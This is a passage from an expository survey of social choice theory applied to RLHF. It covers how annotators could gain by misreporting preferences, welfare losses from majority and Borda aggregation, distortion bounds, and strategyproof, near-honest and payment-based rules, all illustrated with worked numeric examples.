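Larger groups can still change the result by lying. If a ninth annotator ranks the responses B, A, C and everyone is honest, A beats B by 5 to 4 and C by 8 to 1. If all four B supporters instead say that C beats A, C wins that pair by 5 to 4. A still beats B, and B still beats C, so each response has one win and the fit gives all three the same reward. This moves B from second place into a three-way tie. If each tied response has an equal chance of being chosen, the lie benefits B supporters who find B far better than A and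 A only a little better than C.

Majority labels also discard the size of each majority. A 5 to 4 vote gets the same label as an 8 to 1 vote, although the margin may contain some information about how strongly people feel.

Xiao and colleagues point out that in practice each pair usually gets only one label, because a second would double the cost. That label is also the majority label, so standard training already follows the Copeland rule. A response that wins all its comparisons in the data gets the highest reward. But this guarantee applies only to the labels collected, and most annotators might have preferred a different response. Each pair also depends on a single person, whose false answer no other vote can offset.

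### Limiting what a group can gain

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to limit the influence of false answers without ruling out every gain from them. Their policy gives each response a probability proportional to the share of votes it gets against its strongest rival.

For the eight honest annotators, the shares are 5/8 for A, 3/8 for B and 1/8 for C. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 5/9 for A, 3/9 for B and 1/9 for C. After the B supporters lie, A's share falls to 4/8 and the others stay the same, so B's probability rises from 33.3% to 37.5%. Under a policy that always picks the response with the most wins, the same lie raised B's probability from 0% to 100%.

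The paper proves a general limit for a group of annotators with the same favorite. Let w be the group's share of the population and u its favorite's share of the votes against the strongest rival when everyone is honest. By lying, the group cannot raise the probability of its favorite above

u / (u + 1 − w).

The group can't increase u, because its members already choose their favorite in every comparison. They can reduce the share of every other response, but not below the proportion of annotators who rank it first. These proportions add up to 1 − w, which gives the formula. For the B supporters, u and w are both 3/8, so the limit is 37.5%, which is what their lie achieved. The limit is never higher than (1 + w)/2. If neither u nor w exceeds one half, the group can't push its favorite above 50%.

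This is weaker than strategyproofness, because the B supporters still gained from lying. It also measures a group's success only by the probability of its favorite. Their lie made C slightly more likely too, and the formula doesn't account for how much they mind that.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people. They simulated groups that misreported their rankings and measured how much the misreporting raised the probability of each group's favorite. The average gain was 0.061 under standard RLHF and 0.012 under Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of the comparisons. With a setting that shifts extra probability toward the leading movies, the new method reduced the gain to less than 0.001.

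Nash learning selects a response that beats every other response by majority whenever one exists. The smaller gain from lying under Nash learning fits the suggestion in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that rules with this property are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging. The simulations show how much lying could achieve on one dataset, not how often people would lie.

The extra robustness made the recommendations less popular. Movies chosen by the purely proportional version won about 60% of comparisons with a random alternative, versus 78% under standard RLHF. Concentrating the policy on the leading movies raised the win rate to the same 78%, but some people's favorites then had almost no chance of being recommended.

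## How much welfare is lost when every preference counts the same

Even when all annotators answer honestly and make no mistakes, counting their answers equally can select the response with lower average welfare. With only two responses, a simple condition determines when this happens.

### When the majority picks the worse response

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer A, and suppose it is more than half. Let m be the mean preference strength of this majority, and s the mean strength of the minority who prefer B. Choosing A instead of B adds p·m to average welfare through the people who gain, and subtracts (1 − p)·s through the people who lose. The majority is therefore wrong exactly when

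p·m < (1 − p)·s.

The loss in average welfare is then (1 − p)·s − p·m.

In the ten-annotator example, p is 0.6, m is 0.1 and s is 0.9, so the two sides are 0.06 and 0.36. A wins the vote but provides one sixth of B's total utility. The next table varies how strongly the four B supporters feel and keeps the six A supporters the same.

| Strength of each B supporter (s) | Average welfare of A | Average welfare of B | Welfare from the vote, as a share of the best possible |
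|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 17% |

The majority's choice also gives the higher total welfare until s reaches 0.15, one and a half times the preference strength of the A supporters. The designer can't tell from the vote whether s has passed this point, because it is 6 to 4 in every row.

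The ratio of the votes, 6 to 4, is also one and a half. In general, the majority is wrong only if the ratio of the minority's mean strength to the majority's is larger than the ratio of the votes. With a 9 to 1 vote, the dissenter would have to care more than nine times as much as the average member of the majority. A lopsided vote is therefore better evidence about welfare than a close one, but it isn't proof. If the nine each have a strength of 0.1 and the dissenter has 0.95, the dissenter's response has the higher average welfare.

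No welfare is lost if both camps have the same mean strength, because the majority's side, p·m, is then always larger. This holds however much strengths vary within each camp. A designer with no idea which camp cares more can reasonably follow the majority, but designers often have some idea. If most annotators find a joke mildly funny and a few find it insulting, the few probably care more.

The 17% in the last row depends on where the zero point of utility is set. If every utility in the example were higher by 1, the averages would be 1.06 and 1.36, and the vote would deliver 78% of the best possible welfare, but the loss would still be 0.30. Ratios of welfare are meaningful only if zero has a fixed meaning, such as the utility of a response that is worthless to the annotator.

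### What votes reveal about welfare

Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, asks how much a planner can infer about welfare from votes. The planner can infer nothing useful without some restriction on people's utilities. Manski then assumes that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and that the planner knows how much utility people get from the existing policy, A. For the proposed policy, B, the planner has only an honest vote in which everyone takes part.

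Suppose A is the response that a model gives now, and the designer has somehow measured its utility for each of the ten annotators. It is 0.1 for the six who prefer A and 0 for the four who prefer B. The utility of B is then between 0 and 0.1 for each of the six and between 0 and 1 for each of the four, so the average welfare of B is between 0 and 0.46.

That range includes 0.06, the average welfare of A, so the designer still doesn't know which response is better. Manski proves that this always happens. B may be only slightly better than A for those who prefer it and only slightly worse for the others, which would make the two averages almost equal.

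The designer can still limit the largest possible loss. Keeping A could lose up to 0.40 in average welfare, if B is worth 0.46, while switching to B could reduce it by at most 0.06. A designer who wants to minimize the largest possible loss would therefore switch, although B lost the vote. In general, a designer following this rule, known as minimax regret, adopts the proposal if its share of the vote is greater than the average welfare of the status quo. B's share is 40%, well above A's average welfare of 0.06. If A were worth 0.9 to each of its six supporters, its average welfare would be 0.54 and the designer would keep it.

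Other attitudes to uncertainty can lead to a different choice. A designer who looks only at the worst case for each option would always keep A, because B might be worse. Manski knows of no existing voting procedure in which the threshold rises with the welfare of the status quo.

This rule selects the better response in the example, but it requires the designer to know how good A is on a scale with fixed ends. Forced choices don't provide that information, and annotators who want B could help B by understating A's score.

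Some writers are more optimistic about votes alone. Manski quotes the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who argued in 1977 that democracy does take account of intensity, since people who care little about an outcome are less likely to vote or to persuade others. Contractors who must judge every pair they receive cannot express indifference by abstaining. Manski also cites the social choice theorist Marcus Pivato, who called it "a mild assumption" that the majority's choice also has the higher welfare. For two responses, this means that the median and mean preferences favor the same one. The assumption fails for the ten annotators, and a designer who has only their votes cannot check it.

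### More than two responses

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) introduced a general measure of this loss in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*. The distortion of a voting rule is the highest possible average welfare divided by the average welfare of the response the rule selects, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the votes. A distortion of 1 means the rule never loses any welfare, and a distortion of 6 means it might deliver only a sixth of the highest possible average.

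Without some restriction on utilities, majority rule has unbounded distortion even with two responses. If the six A supporters' utility for A shrinks from 0.1 toward zero, the vote stays the same while the ratio of B's welfare to A's grows without limit. A designer who ignores the votes and picks one of N responses at random gets the best one with probability 1/N, and so gets at least 1/N of the best possible welfare on average. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) notes that if utilities are unrestricted, no use of the annotators' rankings can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

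Researchers therefore normalize utilities, usually by assuming that each person's utilities for all the responses add up to 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons for doing this. Spreading a total of 1 over the responses resembles having one vote, and it stops people from gaining influence by multiplying all their utilities. Aziz also admits the "self-serving" reason that researchers can prove little without normalization.

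Normalization gives each person the same fixed total of utility to divide among the responses. The classical bounds therefore measure only the loss from not knowing how each person divides that total, and they leave out the possibility that one person has more at stake than another. In the ten-annotator example, normalization makes the welfare totals equal to the vote counts, so A has the higher welfare and the loss disappears by assumption.

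That loss can still be large. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, give an example with two options and a tied vote. Half the people value both options at about 1/2 but slightly prefer A, while the other half value B at 1 and A at 0. If A wins the tie, average welfare is about 1/4, compared with 3/4 for B. This factor of 3 is the worst case for majority rule with two options. The worst case shrinks as the majority for A grows, falling to 2.33 when 60% prefer A.

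For rules that select one response, worst-case distortion grows quickly with the number of responses, N. Under plurality, every annotator names a favorite and the response with the most votes wins. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) shows that plurality's distortion is at most N². The winner must be the favorite of at least 1/N of the annotators. Each of them values it at 1/N or more, since a favorite is worth at least as much as the average response. The winner's average welfare is therefore at least 1/N², and no response can have more than 1.

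No rule that always selects a single response from the rankings can do much better. Here is a version of the argument that Anshelevich and colleagues sketch, with 100 annotators and 12 responses. Ten of the responses are each the favorite of ten annotators. The remaining two are Y, which fifty annotators rank second, and Z, which the other fifty rank second.

- Suppose the rule selects X, the favorite of ten annotators who rank Z second. These ten may value all 12 responses equally, at 1/12 each, while nobody else values X at all. X then has a total utility of 0.83. The fifty annotators who rank Y second may value it at 1/2, which brings Y to 25.83, or 31 times as much.
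- Suppose the rule selects Y or Z. Every annotator may value only their own favorite, so the selected response is worth nothing to anyone.

With N responses, the first case gives a ratio of about N²/4. For 100 responses, the best possible distortion is therefore between about 2,450 and 10,000.

A rule can reduce the worst case by choosing at random among several responses. Anshelevich and colleagues describe a rule that gives every response an equal chance half the time. The other half of the time, it picks each response with probability proportional to its score, where each annotator gives one point to their first choice, half a point to their second, a third of a point to their third and so on. The rule's distortion grows only slightly faster than √N. Ebadian and colleagues found a more complicated rule whose distortion grows in proportion to √N, the slowest growth possible.

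To see why √N is a limit, imagine 100 annotators and 100 responses, ten of which are each the favorite of ten annotators. Any rule must give at least one of these ten responses a probability of 10% or less. Suppose that response's ten supporters value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other ninety annotators value every response at 0.01. The response then has a total utility of 10.9, and every other response has 0.9. The rule's expected total is at most 1.9, less than a fifth of the 10.9 that was possible.

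A language model can follow such a rule because it already gives different responses with different probabilities. But a model that follows it will often give responses that few people like, even when the annotators' favorite is the best.

**Borda and majority labels.** Ordinary reward-model training, which orders responses by Borda score, has no finite guarantee when choices are noiseless. This example shows why. Nine annotators form three groups of three and judge four responses, W, X, Y and C.

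| Group | Ranking, best to worst | Utility of its favorite | Utility of each other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | W, C, X, Y | 1 | 0 |
| Three annotators | X, C, Y, W | 1 | 0 |
| Three annotators | Y, C, W, X | 1 | 0 |

C beats each of the other responses by 6 to 3, so it has 18 wins and the others have 12 each. This gives C the highest Borda score, although it is worth nothing to anyone. The annotators have to rank responses that they value equally, but the result would be the same if they valued C at a millionth. C also wins if the developer reduces each pair to its majority label. Gölz and colleagues note that any rule has infinite distortion if it always selects a response that beats all the others by majority.

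These results are a poor reason to switch to plurality. Alipour and Goyal (2026) point out in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that plurality ignores most of each ranking and suffers from spoilers, options that take votes from a similar rival. Spoilers would be a serious problem with language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. Alipour and Goyal also prove that Borda's distortion becomes finite when choices are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes.

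The worst case may also be far from typical. *Optimal Voting* (2026) cites a result by Weber that Borda comes close to maximizing welfare in large elections if all utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from the same interval. Under that assumption, each step up a ranking adds the same utility on average, so counting steps estimates utility well. In the example with C, the entire difference in utility is between first and second place. A designer who suspects that annotators see one acceptable answer and several useless ones has more reason to worry about the classical bounds than one who expects quality to vary gradually.

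Other research assumes that people and options are points in a space and that everyone prefers nearer options. Anshelevich and colleagues report that the best rules then choose an option whose total distance from people is at most three times the lowest possible, however many options there are. Gölz and colleagues object that this assumption is too restrictive, because it implies that if one person likes both X and Y, anyone else who likes X must like Y too.

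### Trade-offs between prompts

All these losses come from disagreement between annotators. Whitfill and Slocum prove that binary comparisons can also mislead a developer who has only a single set of preferences to satisfy. Their theorem states that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always select the model the developer likes best among those available. The proof considers a choice between two models:

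1. The models differ on two prompts, say a medical question and a request for a poem. Model 1 gives the better medical answer, and Model 2 writes the better poem.
2. Imagine two possible developers who agree on both of these judgments. One cares more about the medical answer and prefers Model 1 overall. The other cares more about the poem and prefers Model 2.
3. Both developers give the same answer to every binary comparison of responses, so their datasets are identical however many comparisons they make.
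4. The method must then select the same model for both, and one of them gets the model they like less.

The proof depends on the limited choice of models. If a third model gave both the better medical answer and the better poem, either developer could find it from binary comparisons alone, by choosing the better response to each prompt. Preference strength matters only when improving one answer makes another worse.

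Whitfill and Slocum argue that training does involve such trade-offs. They tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO, and 27% of the prompts had a higher loss, meaning a worse fit to the preferred response, than at the start. Training can therefore worsen the fit on some prompts while improving the average, but a better method or a larger model might have avoided the damage.

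They also estimated the welfare loss in a simulation that treated an existing reward model's scores as the true utilities. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter language model on the size of the difference in utility between two responses, and another only on which response was better. The first version reached a 50% higher mean reward. The gap was widest on pairs with large differences and close to zero on pairs with small ones. However, the simulated strengths contained no human error, so real reports, such as the willingness-to-pay answers the researchers also collected, may be less useful.

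Whitfill and Slocum explicitly set aside the problem of combining different people's preferences. Their developer has to compare the importance of a medical answer with that of a poem, but never one person's utility with another's. Doubts that different people's utilities can be put on a common scale therefore don't weaken their theorem, but the theorem also doesn't show that the preferences of the four annotators should override those of the six.

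### The case for counting everyone equally

A designer may deny that counting preferences equally loses anything. In politics, few people think that a citizen who cares twice as much should have two votes. In *Having enough of a say*, Bengtson describes the natural justification for one person, one vote as political equality, the view that everyone should have an equal say in political matters. Bengtson argues that a weaker principle, that everyone should have enough of a say, can support the same rule. On either view, an election that disappoints a passionate minority has not necessarily gone wrong.

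This defense is more convincing when the annotators are the people the model is meant to serve. A company that asks the public how its model should handle political questions might owe each participant an equal say. Forty contractors who judge responses on behalf of millions of users have no claim to an equal say, because the company hired them to help it learn which responses are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that using only the order of people's preferences may be easier to justify for a voting method than for a method of judging which outcome is better for society. The economist Amartya Sen argued that such judgments may require comparing different people's welfare.

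Others doubt that such comparisons are possible. Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". The claim that B has six times the welfare of A is meaningless if nobody can say whose scale is right. According to *Policy Aggregation* (2024), the lack of a universal scale is an especially pressing problem in AI alignment.

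The usual argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi and is summarized in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Suppose you had to choose a response without knowing which of the ten annotators you would be. If each were equally likely, you would have a 60% chance of gaining 0.1 from A and a 40% chance of gaining 0.9 from B, so B would be the better bet. This argument assumes that the annotators' utilities are comparable, but doesn't show how to obtain comparable utilities. The paper contends that even people who accept Harsanyi's ideal may often do better in practice with rules that don't add up utilities.

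Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, offer a more formal defense of a standard that doesn't require comparisons of strength. They justify judging price changes by the median gain or loss across consumers, either in place of the usual mean or alongside it, partly because a few extreme values can dominate a mean and hide inequality. With two responses, going by the median is the same as following the majority. In the ten-annotator example, this hides the losses of the people who do worst, because the median would be the same if the four B supporters lost almost nothing.

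Counting every preference equally can also hurt everyone when the same people judge several prompts. Suppose three annotators each compare responses A and B on three prompts, and each annotator cares mainly about one prompt.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A, by 0.9 | B, by 0.1 | B, by 0.1 |
| Annotator 2 | B, by 0.1 | A, by 0.9 | B, by 0.1 |
| Annotator 3 | B, by 0.1 | B, by 0.1 | A, by 0.9 |

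B wins every prompt by two votes to one. If the worse response is always worth 0, each annotator gets a total of 0.2, but would get 0.9 if A were chosen on all three prompts. All three would prefer that, and multiplying any one annotator's utilities by ten would not change their preference. The objection to equal counting here relies only on each annotator's own view of which prompts matter most, not on comparisons between people. Forced choices don't record that view. The votes would be the same if every preference were equally strong, in which case everyone would be better off with B.

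## Whether any honest procedure could avoid the loss

The losses in the previous section are measured against the choice of a designer who already knows everyone's utilities. A real designer has to ask people for their utilities, and those who gain from exaggerating may not answer honestly. A fairer benchmark is the best procedure that people would answer honestly. If majority voting does as well as that procedure, asking a different question can't recover the lost welfare.

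Whether an honest procedure could avoid the loss depends on how strict the standard of honesty is. Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker than strategyproofness because it requires honesty to be optimal only on average, for someone who expects the others to be honest and knows how likely their possible preferences are. More rules meet this standard, including some that respond to reported preference strength.

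### When majority rule is the best available

Schmitz and Tröger compare rules by the utility people expect before they learn their own preferences. In their model of two options, everyone's utilities follow the same distribution, and a preference of any given strength is as likely to favor A as B. If the utilities are also independent, so that one person's preference gives no information about another's, majority rule gives the highest expected utility of all anonymous rules that meet even the weaker standard. Everyone has the same prospects in advance, so they all agree on which rule is best, and the result requires no comparison of utility between people.

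As with strategyproof rules, people will report strength honestly only if the strength they report makes no difference to them. The average probability of B must therefore be the same, q⁺, for every report in favor of B, and the same, q⁻, for every report in favor of A. A person's expected utility is then the difference q⁺ − q⁻ multiplied by a constant that depends only on how strongly people feel. A rule can therefore raise welfare only by making the result match people's preferences more often, and majority rule does this best.

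An example from the paper shows that such a rule can respond to strength with no benefit. Two annotators each have a utility of −2, −1, 1 or 2 for response B, all equally likely, and a utility of 0 for A. The rule selects B if both prefer it, tosses a coin if they disagree with equal strength, and otherwise selects A. Someone who prefers B gets it with probability 5/8 whether they report 1 or 2, because the strength they report only changes which opposing report leads to a coin toss.

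The expected total utility is 0.75, the same as a majority vote with ties broken by a coin toss would give. A designer who knew the true utilities could get 0.875. The loss of 0.125 comes from not knowing people's preferences, and replacing the forced choice with another question would not recover it.

The best rule changes if supporters of one option usually feel more strongly. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, state the result for n people whose utilities are independent and follow the same distribution. Let a be the mean strength among people who prefer A, and b the mean strength among people who prefer B. The best rule selects B when its number of supporters is greater than

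n · a / (a + b).

If the designer of the ten-annotator project knew in advance that a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, the threshold would be 1, so B would need only two votes to win, and it has four. This rule is strategyproof because it only counts votes, yet it selects the response with the higher average welfare.

The designer has to learn the two mean strengths from somewhere other than these annotators' reports, and must also know which response is which. For example, past complaints about jokes might supply the strengths, but they help only if the designer can tell which of two new responses contains the joke.

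### When minorities tend to care more

Annotators' preferences are rarely independent. If one annotator strongly prefers A because B contains a factual error, others probably prefer A too. Schmitz and Tröger show that majority rule remains the best strategyproof rule under this kind of positive dependence, which statisticians call affiliation. Majority rule can fail to be the best when people in the minority tend to care more than people in the majority.

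Their example has three people and utilities for B of −3, −1, 1 or 3, with the utility of A again set at 0. The following version uses simpler probabilities and has two equally likely situations. In one, each person independently has a 90% chance of slightly preferring A (−1) and a 10% chance of strongly preferring B (3). In the other, the signs are reversed, so each person has a 90% chance of slightly preferring B (1) and a 10% chance of strongly preferring A (−3).

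Suppose exactly one person prefers B. The first situation then has a 90% chance, and B's total utility in it is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The second has a 10% chance, and B's total in it is 1 − 3 − 3 = −5. The expected total is 0.4, so B is the better choice although two of the three people prefer A. The same calculation favors A when only one person prefers A.

| Rule | Expected total utility |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 1.044 |
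| Follow one person drawn at random | 1.080 |
| Follow a unanimous vote, otherwise toss a coin | 1.098 |
| Follow a unanimous vote, otherwise follow the lone dissenter | 1.152 |
| Choose with full knowledge of the utilities | 1.287 |

The coin-toss rule is the best strategyproof rule in this example. More generally, Schmitz and Tröger prove that in their model, some rule that follows the majority if it is large enough and tosses a coin otherwise is always optimal among anonymous strategyproof rules. Ordinary majority rule is the special case in which any majority is large enough.

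A rule that follows the lone dissenter does better still, but it meets only the weaker standard. If you prefer B and vote for it, B wins whenever the other two people agree with each other, which happens 82% of the time. If you vote for A instead, B wins only when they disagree. Honesty is therefore better on average, but anyone who knew the other two disagreed would want to lie. Schmitz and Tröger call the rule "rather fragile".

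None of these rules relies on people's reports of how strongly they feel. They improve on majority rule by using the designer's knowledge that people in the minority tend to care more. That pattern might hold for prompts about a minority's religion or disability, but a designer who is wrong about it would reduce welfare by departing from majority rule.

### Annotators with different stakes

The discussion so far assumes that nobody can tell in advance which annotators will have more at stake. Azrieli and colleagues drop this assumption but keep utilities independent. With two people, a vote with the right threshold is still the best anonymous rule that meets the weaker standard, but with three or more, a rule that uses reported strength can do better.

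In their construction, annotators 1 and 2 have high stakes. Each has a utility for B of either 10 or −100, with equal probability. Annotator 3 has a utility of either 1 or −1. The utility of A is 0 for everyone. (To satisfy their assumptions, the researchers also give each annotator a tiny chance of having the others' values, which hardly affects the totals.)

If the designer can only count votes, it is best to select B only when all three annotators prefer it. With two votes for B, there would be almost a two-thirds chance that the third annotator would lose 100. All three prefer B one time in eight, and B is then worth 10 + 10 + 1 = 21, so the expected total is 21/8, or about 2.6.

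The better rule also selects B when the reports are 10, 10 and −1. This case has probability 1/8 and adds 19/8 to the expected total, bringing it to 5. But annotator 3 could now block B by reporting −100 instead of −1. To remove this incentive, the rule also selects B if all three annotators report −100. Reporting −100 then prevents B when the other two report 10, but leads to B being selected when they both report −100, which is equally likely. A further exception for reports of 1, 1 and −100 makes an annotator who prefers B equally well off reporting 1 or 10.

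The designer would therefore have to promise to select B even when everyone gives it the worst possible score. The balance of incentives also depends on the exact probabilities, which the designer and all the annotators must know. The rule is not strategyproof, and no anonymous rule that responds to preference strength could be.

The designer can also get 5 points more simply, by ignoring annotator 3 and selecting B when annotators 1 and 2 both vote for it. Azrieli and colleagues cite an earlier proof that rules based only on the direction of preferences are always optimal in this setting if anonymity is not required. Reported strength helps in their example only because the designer may not treat annotators differently based on who they are. An annotation project usually records who gave each label, so it can give more weight to the forced choices of people with higher stakes, if it can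 justify the unequal weights.

### Three or more responses

An annotator ranking three responses can also express how close the middle one is to the best. Kim (2013) shows in *Ordinal Versus Cardinal Voting Rules* that a rule can use this information and still give people a reason to be honest.

Kim's example has two people and three options. Each person's favorite is worth 1 to them, their least favorite is worth 0, and the middle option is equally likely to have any value in between. All rankings are equally likely. The best rule based only on rankings gives 1 point to a favorite, half a point to a middle option and none to a least favorite. The option with the most points wins, which gives an expected total utility of 114/72, or about 1.58.

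Kim's rule also requires a report of whether the middle option is worth more or less than 1/√2, or about 0.71. The middle option gets 0.85 points if the answer is "more" and 0.35 if it is "less". This raises the expected total to 117/72, or about 1.63.

People answer honestly because exaggerating their preference for the middle option now also makes their favorite less likely to win. Giving the high answer raises the middle option's chance of winning by about 20 percentage points, but about 14 of these come from the favorite and only 6 from the least favorite. If the favorite is worth 1 and the least favorite 0, exaggerating helps exactly when the middle option is worth more than 0.71. With only two responses there is no such tradeoff, because any probability taken from the worse one goes to the better one.

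Kim proves that a rule of this kind beats every rule based on rankings whenever there are at least three options and at least five people whose independent utilities follow the same distribution. The theorem covers only the weaker standard of honesty, and it requires that no option be expected to be more popular than another. If people know that B and C are popular, someone who ranks A first and B a close second may claim to like B best to keep C from winning. Annotators who compare a careful answer with two obviously bad ones would likewise know which answer is likely to be popular.

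Kim's rule also can't correct the loss in the ten-annotator example. It measures the middle response against each annotator's own best and worst, so it can't be used to tell whether one annotator has more at stake overall than another.

### What honest rules can never measure

*Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) proves that any strategyproof rule must ignore the overall scale of each person's utilities, except in rare borderline cases. If one annotator's utilities are all ten times as large as another's, both rank every lottery over the responses in the same order, so both would choose the same report. The rule can treat them differently only where they are indifferent between the results.

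If the result also varies continuously with people's reports, these exceptions disappear, but the rule may still respond to relative strength. In one of the paper's examples, a single person ranks A above B and B above C, and values B at θ on a scale where A is worth 1 and C is worth 0. The rule selects A with probability 1/2 − θ²/4, B with probability θ/2, and C otherwise.

| Reported θ | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
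|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49% | 10% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 40% | 26% |

Someone whose true θ is 0.2 expects a utility of 0.51 from an honest report and 0.42 from claiming 0.8. Someone whose true θ is 0.8 expects 0.66 from honesty and 0.57 from claiming 0.2. The rule elicits honest reports of relative strength, but it does so by choosing the worst response at least a quarter of the time.

Ehlers and colleagues rule out even this with a stricter condition called uniform continuity. Roughly, a small change in the reported utilities must always have a small effect, even when all the utilities are close to zero. An honest rule that meets this condition can use only the ranking.

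This doesn't contradict the other results. Kim's rule jumps from one score to another at 0.71, so it isn't continuous. For the weaker standard of honesty, Ehlers and colleagues restrict only the average probabilities that a person faces. In the construction by Azrieli and colleagues, these already didn't depend on strength, since annotators 1 and 2 each had a 50% chance of getting B whether they reported 1 or 10. With two options, the average probabilities can't depend on strength under any honest rule, whether or not it is continuous.

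Continuity is a mild restriction in theory, but it matters little for the design of feedback forms because a question with a few buttons always has jumps. An annotator near the boundary between two buttons can change the recorded answer with a tiny change of mind. The result about scale is a bigger obstacle, because the designer of the ten-annotator project needs to know whether B matters more to its four supporters than A matters to the other six.

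### Guarantees in the worst case

The results about expected welfare depend on how preferences are distributed. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, instead ask what a strategyproof rule can guarantee whatever voters' preferences are. Their benchmark is range voting, which adds up everyone's scores and picks the option with the highest total. They scale each voter's utilities so that their favorite option has utility 1 and their least favorite has utility 0. With two options, this scaling again removes the loss from majority voting by assumption.

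One proposed rule for N options picks one at random three quarters of the time. Otherwise, it picks a random voter and then a random option from that voter's top √N. The rule guarantees at least 0.37 · N^(−3/4) of the best possible welfare. With 100 options this is only 1.2%, hardly better than the 1% that a completely random choice guarantees.

*Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2013) improves the guarantee to one proportional to N^(−2/3). Lee's rule draws a voter, then half the time picks that voter's favorite and half the time picks at random from their top N^(1/3) options (the top ten if there are 1,000). If the number of options grows eightfold, the guarantee falls to about a quarter, while that of a random choice falls to an eighth. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen had already proved that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can have a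 guarantee that falls more slowly.

Asking voters how strong their preferences are can slightly improve the welfare that a strategyproof rule guarantees. With three options and many voters, the best strategyproof rule based on rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1% of the best possible welfare. A strategyproof rule that picks one voter at random and uses the preference strengths on that voter's ballot can guarantee more than 66%, but no strategyproof rule can guarantee 94%.

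*On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Bhaskar and Ghosh, 2018) proves a similar result when each person's utilities add up to 1. The distortion of any strategyproof rule grows at least in proportion to √N, even if the rule asks for exact utilities. The rule from the previous section that mixes a random choice with points for each rank comes close to this limit, and it is strategyproof because it amounts to drawing one annotator and favoring the responses they rank highest. So in the worst case, honest reports of strength can add very little to honest rankings.

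Such rules sometimes pick at random even when everybody has the same favorite. Bhaskar and Ghosh show that a strategyproof rule that always selects a unanimous favorite has a distortion at least proportional to N. A developer who mostly wants to find good responses would lose a lot by accepting a rule that can miss a unanimous favorite in exchange for a better guarantee on distortion.

### Rules that are almost honest

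A procedure can avoid nearly all of the loss if it lets people gain slightly from lying. For any positive δ, Bhaskar and Ghosh describe a rule whose distortion is close to 1 and under which nobody can gain more than δ by lying. An annotator might not bother to lie for such a small gain if a profitable lie is hard to find. But if the lie is as obvious as giving the maximum score, a small gain may be enough to motivate it.

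They also study what happens if a designer selects the response with the highest reported total, as in range voting, and people report strategically. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Some equilibria are arbitrarily bad, but those that people reach by adjusting to one another in a plausible way, called natural dynamics, have welfare close to the best possible.

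This is weak support for asking annotators to rate strength. The researchers assume that everyone's utilities have the same total, but the ten annotators have very different amounts at stake. When all ten report the extreme, A wins even though it is the worse response, and no annotator can change the result alone. Most annotators also never see the others' reports, so they can't adjust to them.

Getting enough information is easy if people are honest. Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2020), in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, consider a format in which each person sees an independently chosen threshold and approves the options whose utility exceeds it. If the designer draws thresholds uniformly between 0 and 1, each B supporter in the ten-annotator example would approve B 90% of the time, and each A supporter would approve A 10% of the time.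 The expected numbers of approvals are 3.6 for B and 0.6 for A, the same as their total utilities. The annotators only answer yes or no, but someone who wants B to win can still help it by saying yes whatever the threshold.

### Charging for influence

A designer could also make exaggeration expensive. The best-known method is the pivotal mechanism, which selects the option with the highest total reported value and charges anyone whose report changes the decision. The charge equals the loss the change causes the others. If one person values B at 2 and another at −1, B wins and the first person pays 1. Honesty is a dominant strategy, and the decision is always efficient.

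Drexl and Kleiner show in *Why Voting?* that voting can still leave people better off, because the charges are a loss too. In their example, two people have independent values for B, spread evenly between −3 and 3.

| Procedure | Expected total utility after charges |
|---|---|
| Choose with full knowledge of the values | 1 |
| Select B only if both people vote for it | 0.75 |
| Pivotal mechanism | 0.5 |

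Refunding the charges is difficult because a refund that depended on the recipient's own report would change what they want to report. But whatever the others report, the recipient could make a report that would leave nobody owing anything, and the refund would then need outside money. Drexl and Kleiner prove that this rules out all refunds if the rule is strategyproof, treats everyone alike, involves no chance and lets people abstain. Under these conditions, a vote with the right threshold is better than any rule with charges for many common distributions of independent values.

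The result depends on these conditions. With four people, a designer can decide using only three people's reports and give the charges they pay to the fourth. In the paper's example, this raises expected welfare from 36/32 under the best vote to 39/32. Charges also do better than voting in a sufficiently large group if the designer doesn't know which side cares more and the expected vote is the same either way. The ten-annotator example has this problem, since no threshold can distinguish a passionate minority from a mild one.

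An annotation project can also avoid the loss by using outside money from the developer. In the two-person example, the developer could add the expected charges of 0.5 to the annotators' fixed pay and break even on average. The annotators would then get the full expected utility of 1.

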